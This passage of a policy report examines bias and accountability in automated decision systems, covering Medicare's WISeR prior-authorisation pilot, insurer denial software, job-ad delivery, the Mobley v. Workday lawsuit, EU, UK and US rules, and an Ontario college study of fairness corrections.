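In Texas, the contractor Cohere Health approved about 62% of requests at first and 84% after a physician's review. Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026) takes these figures from the Washington Post and warns that they cover one state for a short time. If they describe the same requests, physicians approved 22 of every 38 that were not approved at first, so human review changed many outcomes. However, the software may have been designed to send every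 doubtful case to a person.

Healthcare Dive reports that Medicare Advantage plans approve 92% of requests fully or partly. Insurers' denial rates ranged from 2% to 25% in 2025, according to *Prior authorization denials vary widely among insurers, first-of-its-kind data shows* (Hughes, 2026). The 16% that Cohere still refused after review falls within that range. Neither comparison is exact, because CMS chose the WISeR procedures for their history of overuse.

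In Washington state, by contrast, Virtix Health denied more requests than it approved in the first three months, according to EFF. The total number of denials is uncertain, because EFF counts over 20,000 by two contractors in that period, while Terzo reports 5,944, also for two contractors. In a June letter published by the Office of Rep. DelBene (2026), members of Congress asked CMS for the numbers of approved, denied and dismissed requests in every state, along with appeal rates.

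CMS itself complained to four of the six contractors between January and March. Hanson describes the letters and the replies:

| Contractor | CMS's complaint | Written reply in the released records |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days instead of the permitted three | Took full responsibility and said it had fixed most causes |
| Zyter, Arizona | No decision letters sent to doctors or patients | Blamed technical faults and a late start, and said clinical reviews were unaffected |
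| Virtix, Washington | Blank or incomplete letters, and questionable patterns of denials | None |
| Innovaccer, Ohio | Online portal still closed after an extended deadline | None |

CMS demanded a corrective plan from Innovaccer and threatened to withhold payment. EFF says that CMS required a plan from Virtix too.

Patients in Washington state waited longer for approval of their care. At the University of Washington's hospitals, the approval time for urgent requests rose from one day to 15 to 20 days, according to a report from Sen. Cantwell's office. In a survey of 16 Washington hospitals, procedures that used to take about two weeks took four to eight weeks just to gain approval. Cohen says the records contain reports of patient harm. Hanson notes that CMS's letters do not establish that anyone lost necessary care.

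CMS defends the pilot by saying that it applies existing coverage rules to a short list of procedures, excludes emergencies and protects patients from treatment that could hurt them. CMS wants contractors to approve requests automatically wherever possible. Some doctors have been hopeful. Texas Medicine Today's *WISeR Online Prior Auth Process for Original Medicare Shows Promise* reports that, according to Cohere, most online requests are approved in real time.

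### Whether some patients lose more than others

A contractor with a high denial rate could be wrongly denying the same share of good requests from every group, so the rate alone does not show a disparity. The denial figures above are not broken down by race, sex, income or disability. In its complaint, EFF (2026) sought records partly to find out whether the pilot risks discriminatory denials.

Appeals could create a disparity between two groups even if the contractor wrongly denied both at the same rate. Suppose it wrongly denies 10% of good requests from groups A and B, and 80% of appeals succeed. If people in A appeal half of these denials and people in B appeal a tenth, 6% of good requests from A end in a lasting denial, compared with 9.2% from B. The contractor earns $828 on average per wrongful denial in B, compared with $540 in A. Software trained to predict which denials will stand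 could learn to deny B more often, though no evidence here shows that a WISeR contractor has trained its software this way.

Extra steps also burden some patients more than others. *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes a cattle farmer in rural Oklahoma who drives two and a half hours to a clinic for spinal injections. Because of the new approval step, he made the journey twice for one injection. A patient living near the clinic would have lost far less time.

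### Incentive, poor software or genuine waste

Contractors might deny many requests because they profit from denials, because their systems work badly, or because doctors request many procedures that Medicare should not cover.

The missing letters and the late portal seem to come more from bad systems and a rushed start than from greed, because a contractor earns nothing from a request it never answers, and delays lower its quality score. The payment formula alone can't explain why Cohere approved 84% of requests and Virtix fewer than half, since both work under it. Virtix's software may be stricter, or Washington's doctors may send weaker requests. The formula could still be pushing all six contractors towards denial, some more than others.

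Waste is also plausible, because traditional Medicare pays doctors for each service, which can encourage unnecessary ones. Yaver (2026), a critic of the pilot, acknowledges this in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?*. But a fall in spending would not prove that the denials were right. On the day WISeR began, CMS also cut the price it pays for skin substitutes, which treat chronic wounds. Think Global Health's *AI-Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans* reports that the price cut alone should reduce spending on them by 90%.

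CMS chose the six states partly because it could compare them with other states. *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model*, by the health policy research group KFF, uses Medicare claims from 2019 to 2025, which could serve as a baseline. These comparisons could measure the effect of the whole pilot but not the effect of payment alone, because the software, the paperwork and the new fees all began together.

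To separate the explanations, CMS could randomly assign requests to contractors paid a share of savings or contractors paid a flat fee per review. Both groups would start with the same software and be free to adjust it, since that is one way they might respond to how they are paid. Independent clinicians who don't know how each contractor was paid would then check random samples of both approvals and denials.

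- If the incentive matters, wrongful denials should be more common among the contractors that share in savings.
- If the software is poor, errors should be common under both kinds of payment, and probably include wrongful approvals.
- If the requests are wasteful, the clinicians should uphold most denials under both.

More than one of these explanations could be true. The same samples would reveal any disparity between groups of patients if CMS recorded each patient's group. CMS could also run a cheaper check on existing cases. The payment rises with the price of the procedure, so if the incentive explanation is right, there should be more wrongful denials of expensive procedures than of cheap ones that are equally hard to judge.

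### Earlier disputes over insurers

Private insurers have a similar incentive without a special formula. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months with the help of a computer system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed that account and said the system was a simple way to check claims and speed up payment.

A lawsuit filed the same year alleges that UnitedHealth used software called nH Predict to cut off care for elderly patients, and that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed. UnitedHealth says the software does not make coverage decisions. In 2025 a judge allowed part of the case to continue, without ruling on whether the allegations are true. Even if the 90% figure is right, it is not the error rate for all denials, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

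A US Senate subcommittee used UnitedHealthcare's own documents to establish that the company's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. The insurer was automating more of its reviews at the time. The rise fits the incentive explanation, but the subcommittee did not show how many of the extra denials were wrong or whether the software caused them.

### When one group costs more to reach

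Payment can also produce a disparity that benefits nobody in particular. In *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) ran a Facebook advertisement in 191 countries for careers in science and technology. They asked Facebook to show it to men and women alike, but over 20% more men than women saw it.

Lambrecht and Tucker attributed the gap to price. Other advertisers pay more to reach women, especially younger ones, so software that looks for the cheapest views shows the advertisement to more men. The software had not learned that women were uninterested, because women who saw the advertisement were slightly more likely than men to click on it. The gap also did not follow differences between countries in how women were treated. The same process occurs in Dwork and Ilvento's example, where a seller of household goods outbids a recruiter.

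Suppose that showing an advertisement costs 5 cents for a man and 6 cents for a woman, and an employer has $600. If it spends half on each, it reaches 6,000 men and 5,000 women, a ratio of 0.83 women to each man. If it reaches equal numbers instead, it gets about 5,450 of each, or roughly 90 fewer views in total. If the software spends the whole budget wherever views are cheapest, it reaches 12,000 men and no women. Compared with that, reaching equal numbers would give the employer about 9% fewer views.

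This gap is caused by what other advertisers bid, so an unbiased model of who likes science would not remove it. The operator of the delivery software could remove it by setting the software to equalise views and accepting the extra cost. Rules against targeting job advertisements by sex can make it hard for the employer to correct the gap. The study measured who saw an advertisement, so it doesn't show how many women missed out on a job.

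### Ranking people for a few places

Scarcity can widen a relative gap between groups even when the ranking becomes more accurate. Suppose an agent ranks applicants on some quality, such as skill with a particular program, that follows a bell curve of the same width in groups A and B. The average in group B is *d* standard deviations lower than in group A, perhaps because fewer people in it have had training. If *r* is the correlation between the agent's score and the real quality within each group (0 for pure noise, 1 for a perfect score), the groups' average scores differ by *rd* standard deviations, because noise in the score shrinks the measured difference.

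If the cut-off is *t* standard deviations above group A's average score, the impact ratio is

[1 − Φ(*t* + *rd*)] / [1 − Φ(*t*)],

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *x*. With *d* at 0.5, doubling the accuracy from 0.4 to 0.8 has these effects:

| Share of group A selected | Impact ratio, *r* = 0.4 | Impact ratio, *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| 2% | 0.61 | 0.35 |

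When there are many places, the better ranking lowers B's chances from 84% to 69% of A's. When there are few, it lowers them from 61% to 35% of A's. Having fewer places raises the cut-off, so those selected come only from the far end of the bell curve, where a small shift in the average makes a large proportional difference.

Scarcity has the opposite effect when the gap between the groups' selection rates is measured in percentage points. Under the more accurate ranking, the gap is about 15 points when A's rate is 50% and only 1.3 points when A's rate is 2%. Reporting only one of these measures could make the same system look much better or much worse.

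A noisy ranking is no better for narrowing the gap, because it does so by giving places, partly at random, to people with less of the quality being ranked. Whether the wider gap under a more accurate ranking is unfair depends on what the agent ranks. If it ranks patients by medical need, the sicker group should get more places. In the hospital case that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, ranking by chronic conditions instead of cost gave Black patients a larger share of places. But if the agent ranks applicants by years of unbroken employment, a more accurate score will exclude more carers, and scarcity will increase their relative disadvantage.

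The operator, or whoever funds it, chooses the number of places. In this example, raising A's selection rate from 2% to 50% would lift the impact ratio from 0.35 to 0.69 with no change to the model. The exact figures assume bell curves, which real scores may not follow at the extremes. An employer can check this on its own past applicants by lowering the cut-off in steps and calculating the impact ratio, the gap in percentage points and the cost of the extra interviews at each step.

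## Who is answerable for bias no single party produced

If a hiring agent rejects too many older applicants, the employer can blame the vendor's model, the vendor can blame the employer's settings, and both may be partly right. In the invented test of four versions of a hiring agent, changing the model removed 3 points of the 12-point gap if the employer did it first, but 1 point if the employer had already changed the workflow. Changing the workflow removed 7 points if done first and 5 if done second. A judge could average the two orders and attribute 2 points to the vendor and 6 to the employer, but that split would be a convention, and it would leave 4 points attributed to neither.

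Courts and legislators still have to decide who pays and who must fix what. The best-known attempt is a US lawsuit, *Mobley v. Workday*.

### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells software that employers use to collect and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in 2023, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used its platform and was rejected every time, often within minutes (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*).

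US laws against job discrimination mainly bind employers, and Mobley was not applying to work at Workday. But the main federal statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents. Judge Rita Lin relied on this definition in July 2024, reasoning that a company can't escape liability by handing a traditional function such as hiring to someone else (quoted in JD Supra's *OFCCP Week In Review*, 2024). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws, had supported the theory, arguing that a vendor can become an agent when an employer relies on the results of its screening, according to *Workday AI Bias Suit Suggests Hiring Lessons for Employers*.

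According to Midpage's *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), Judge Lin let the agent theory proceed but dismissed the claims that Workday was an employment agency and that it discriminated on purpose. That left the claim of disparate impact, which is that a practice harms one group more than others, regardless of intent. A plaintiff making this claim must show a significant disparity, identify the practice and show that it caused the disparity.

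Workday can be liable as an agent only if its software takes part in the hiring decision. If an employer used the software only to sort applicants by age and then refused to interview the older ones, Workday would be no more liable than the maker of a spreadsheet. Lin repeated this limit in May 2025, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), which allowed other applicants to join the age claim. The order covers people aged 40 or over who applied through Workday after 24 September 2020 and whose applications its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend. Plaintiffs face a low bar at this stage, as Bloomberg Government points out in *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025).

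Workday objected that any effect would vary by employer. Lin answered that evidence about the whole group could show how much of a disparity came from employers' preferences and how much came from Workday's algorithms. The court now faces the same question about causes that researchers dispute.

Responsibility may not be clear when both an employer and its software contribute to bias. Mobley alleges that a tool called Workday Assessment Connector detects when an employer disfavours candidates from a protected group and then recommends fewer of them. If so, the software turned the employer's prejudice into a pattern. Workday says the tool only connects employers to other companies' AI. Agents built on language models further blur the line between software that applies an employer's criteria, as a spreadsheet does, and software that helps make the decision. An employer may write the instruction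 to avoid career gaps, but the model determines what counts as a gap and how much it matters.

### The 2026 rulings and filings

In June 2026 Lin refused to dismiss claims under California law from people who lived and applied for jobs outside the state, because Workday allegedly directed the screening from its California headquarters. She also kept a claim that the software uses gaps in employment history as a sign of disability, and dismissed one about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. Workday denies wrongdoing and says its technology looks only at job qualifications.

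The plaintiffs then asked to sue on behalf of much larger groups, as Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reported in September. On 10 November Workday opposed that request and asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes both filings. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that two companies built the three disputed features, that each customer switches them on and configures them, and that employers' staff decide whom to reject. It also says there is no evidence its AI assessed most of the 15,000. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages, and gave no opinion on causation.

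The plaintiffs have already answered part of this by arguing that software can shape a decision without making the final one. They cite Workday's website, which advertised "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward". The group in their age claim also excludes applicants to employers that had the AI features switched off. In 2025 Judge Lin accepted that this was enough to notify other applicants, but she will now examine the evidence more strictly. The missing ages are a serious problem because the plaintiffs have to prove an age disparity.

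Workday also says that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features do no harm, since people who sue over rejections will have rejections to report from both kinds of employer. A better test would compare how older and younger applicants fared at the same employer before and after it enabled a feature. If the gap between them widened only afterwards, and nothing else changed, the software would be the likely cause. Researchers could estimate ages from graduation years, as Lin suggested for finding people to notify.

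Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminates.

### Where the rules place the duty

The European Union's AI Act divides duties by role. Vendors of high-risk systems, which include hiring software, must examine their data for bias, build in logging and human oversight, and give deployers instructions. Deployers must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, check that any input data they control are relevant and representative, and keep the logs for at least six months.

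Article 15 of the Act covers feedback loops. If a system continues to learn after it goes on sale, the vendor must reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence its later inputs. This rule fits a hiring model that retrains on recruiters' decisions about the candidates it showed them, but may not apply to an agent whose weights stay fixed while its memory grows, because the article does not specify whether reading old logs counts as learning.

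None of these high-risk duties applies yet. A 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation already restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and seriously affect someone. Where it allows them, people can usually ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency itself makes such a decision when it produces a score that a lender relies on heavily. A vendor can therefore count as the decision-maker, much as in the agent theory. The restriction helps an applicant less when a recruiter weighs the score alongside other evidence.

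British law mostly takes effect when someone deploys a system, which leaves responsibility with users instead of designers, according to UK Parliament's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) criticised this arrangement, finding that large developers have too much freedom to pass liability to deployers, who often have fewer resources and are worse placed to spot risks. The committee wants a new law requiring everyone in the supply chain to take precautions in proportion to their role and the seriousness of the risk. High-risk systems would also need approval before anyone could supply or deploy them (Rijo, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, 2026).

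Some British lawyers see less need for new law. In July the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concluded that English contract and negligence law is generally flexible enough to handle unintended harm from AI, according to the law firm Stevens & Bolton. That flexibility helps a claimant who knows AI affected them, but the parliamentary committee says people often don't know.

In the United States, several state rules make employers responsible for AI bias. Connecticut's SB 5, in force since October 2026, bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect. California's 2025 employment regulations can also apply to vendors, because a company that screens applicants for an employer may count as the employer's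 agent. New York City can fine employers up to $1,500 a day for each violation of its bias-audit law, though in December 2025 the state comptroller criticised the city's enforcement.

By contrast, an April 2025 executive order told federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority, as PintoBrown's *Federal Court Grants Class Certification in Workday AI Case* (2025) notes. The order did not change the statutes, so private suits like Mobley's can continue, but applicants can expect less help from the agency that once supported his theory.

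### Whether the duty reaches someone who can act

For a hiring agent, whether the party with the duty to address a fault is also able to do so depends on the fault. The last column gives a plain reading of the AI Act, which no court has yet tested on such agents.

| Fault | Who can correct it | Who has the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Age penalty from post-training | Developer of the underlying model | Vendor, which must arrange access and help from its suppliers by written agreement |
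| Instruction to avoid career gaps | Deployer | Unclear, since an instruction may not count as input data |
| Skewed ratings in the agent's memory | Vendor and deployer | Vendor, if using memory counts as learning |
| Recruiters who override the agent unevenly | Deployer | Deployer, with oversight features from the vendor |

Legal duties are most poorly matched to the ability to correct bias when an employer turns a general-purpose assistant into a hiring agent. Article 25 can give that employer all the duties of a vendor, even though the employer cannot retrain the model.

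Like control, information can be poorly divided between vendor and employer. Workday told the court that its contracts bar it from looking at applicants' data except under a court order. A vendor in that position can't routinely see whom its algorithm harms, though it could change the algorithm. The employer, which does see the applicants, has no way to change it.

### What a college could fix from outside

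McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Theatre*, tested how much a deployer can do from that position. They used 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario, Canada. The college buys software that predicts which students will finish their programmes on time, and advisers contact those it flags as at risk. The researchers could not experiment on the vendor's model, so they trained a similar one and treated it as closed. They tried six published ways of correcting a model's outputs and checked the results on 42,138 students.

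The table shows the results for international and domestic students. A "missed" student is one who did not succeed although the model predicted they would.

| Correction | Predicted to succeed (international / domestic) | Unsuccessful students missed (international / domestic) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.6% / 75.6% | 56.3% / 43.8% |
| New cut-off shared by all students | 91.6% / 79.4% | 56.4% / 49.9% |
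| Separate adjustment for each group | 91.6% / 75.6% | 56.3% / 43.8% |
| Relabelling of borderline students | 92.1% / 71.3% | 58.2% / 38.4% |
| Flipping of predictions with high bias scores | 91.2% / 75.6% | 55.1% / 43.8% |
| Replacement of predictions using a second model | 95.6% / 75.6% | 77.3% / 43.8% |
| Group cut-offs aimed at a 50% success rate | 43.6% / 47.0% | 8.7% / 16.4% |

Part of the gap in predicted success reflects a real difference, since these rates imply that about 84% of international students and 66% of domestic ones succeeded. The figures in the last column are more worrying, because students whom the model misses never appear on an adviser's list.

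Two corrections widened the gap in predicted success between international and domestic students from 16 points to 20 or more. Both treated the smaller group as disadvantaged, and so favoured international students, whom the model already rated higher. The second-model method changed 706 predictions, all for international students, which took those students off the advisers' lists. By the same arithmetic, roughly four in five of them did not succeed. When the researchers set both methods to favour the group with the lower predicted success rate, relabelling cut the gap to 8.6 points but missed 49.9% of unsuccessful domestic students, and the second-model method changed no predictions.

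The 50% target came closest to equal rates, but it flagged about half of all students. At a college with 15 advisers and 3,000 new students, each adviser would have to contact about 100 students in the first weeks of term.

A correction for gender did similar damage. Flipping predictions nearly equalised the rates at which the model correctly identified successful men and women, but the share of unsuccessful students it missed rose from 56% to 84% for women and from 41% to 73% for men. McConvey and colleagues call this "fairness theatre", meaning that the figures on the college's dashboard converge while the errors affecting students stay the same or get worse.

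The study does not show that access to the model would have solved the problem. The researchers had no comparison in which the college could retrain it, and no method can satisfy every fairness measure when groups succeed at different rates. They also chose to define disadvantage by group size, and a college that knew its students could choose a better definition. The numbers come from one college and a stand-in for the vendor's model. Still, all six methods came from published research, and none reduced the errors for one group without making something else seriously worse. A law that only orders deployers to remove disparities could therefore produce better dashboards but do little to reduce the disparities.

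The college has other options, because it decides what happens after the software flags a student. For example, it could invite every new international student to one meeting, whatever the software predicted.

### Auditing the whole system

A system-level audit follows people through the entire process instead of testing one part. For a hiring agent, it would examine four kinds of evidence:

- **Outcomes from start to finish.** The auditor counts how many people in each group reach an interview and a job, starting with those who could have applied, and reports each employer and position separately.
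- **Logs.** For a sample of decisions, the auditor recovers the instructions, retrieved documents, memories and model version, then reruns the decision with one of them changed.
- **Overrides.** The auditor compares each group's results before and after human review.
- **Appeals.** The auditor checks who appeals, who wins and how long it takes, and reviews a random sample of rejections that nobody challenged.

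The auditor would also need to know each applicant's demographic group. The missing ages in the Workday case show how easily a company can keep years of records without the data needed to test for bias.

There is little evidence that such audits work. Outside researchers found disparities in the hospital program and the pymetrics recommendations, but they had detailed records. The ombudsman who examined Robodebt had to rely on officials who misled him.

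These cases suggest that auditors with good access can find problems, but not that routine audits reduce them. McConvey and colleagues cite earlier research in which a contractual right to audit often achieved little, because the systems were complex and vendors gave only limited cooperation. They recommend contracts that require regular audits, set remedies for disparities above an agreed level and give the institution a right to have the model retrained. A regulator could test whether auditing helps by choosing at random which employers to audit first, then checking whether disparities fall more at those employers than at the ones still waiting.

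### One accountable party or several

The simplest rule would make the employer answerable for all of the bias. The analyst firm Constellation Research argues that customers configure Workday's software for their own needs and that the employer is "ultimately in charge". Under this rule, applicants would know whom to sue, and employers would have a reason to demand test results from vendors and to write compensation for faults into vendor contracts.

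That works for a large company with several vendors to choose from. A small firm or a public college has little bargaining power, and the Ontario results suggest that it may not be able to correct the product either. If the vendor is solely responsible, one repair could reach a great many applicants (Workday says more than 11,500 organisations use its software), but the vendor can't supervise every instruction and every recruiter.

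Shared duties match what each party controls, which is why the British committee favours them. Their main drawback is that each party can blame the other. More than three years after Mobley sued, the two sides still disagree about whether Workday took part in the decisions. The agent theory may also encourage evasion, since a vendor could escape liability by having employers tick boxes that produce the same results as its own recommendations.

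Legislators could combine the two approaches. Each party would have its own duties, but a rejected applicant who proved unlawful discrimination could recover the full loss from either the vendor or the employer (joint and several liability), and the two would then divide the cost. The applicant would not have to prove whether the model contributed 3 points of the gap or 1.

Under this arrangement, a vendor might have to pay damages for a bankrupt customer's prejudice, and might raise its prices to cover the risk or withdraw useful features to reduce it. Dividing the damages would also require good records of what the model recommended and what people changed. If those records are missing, a court could assign the unexplained share to whichever party had the duty to keep them.
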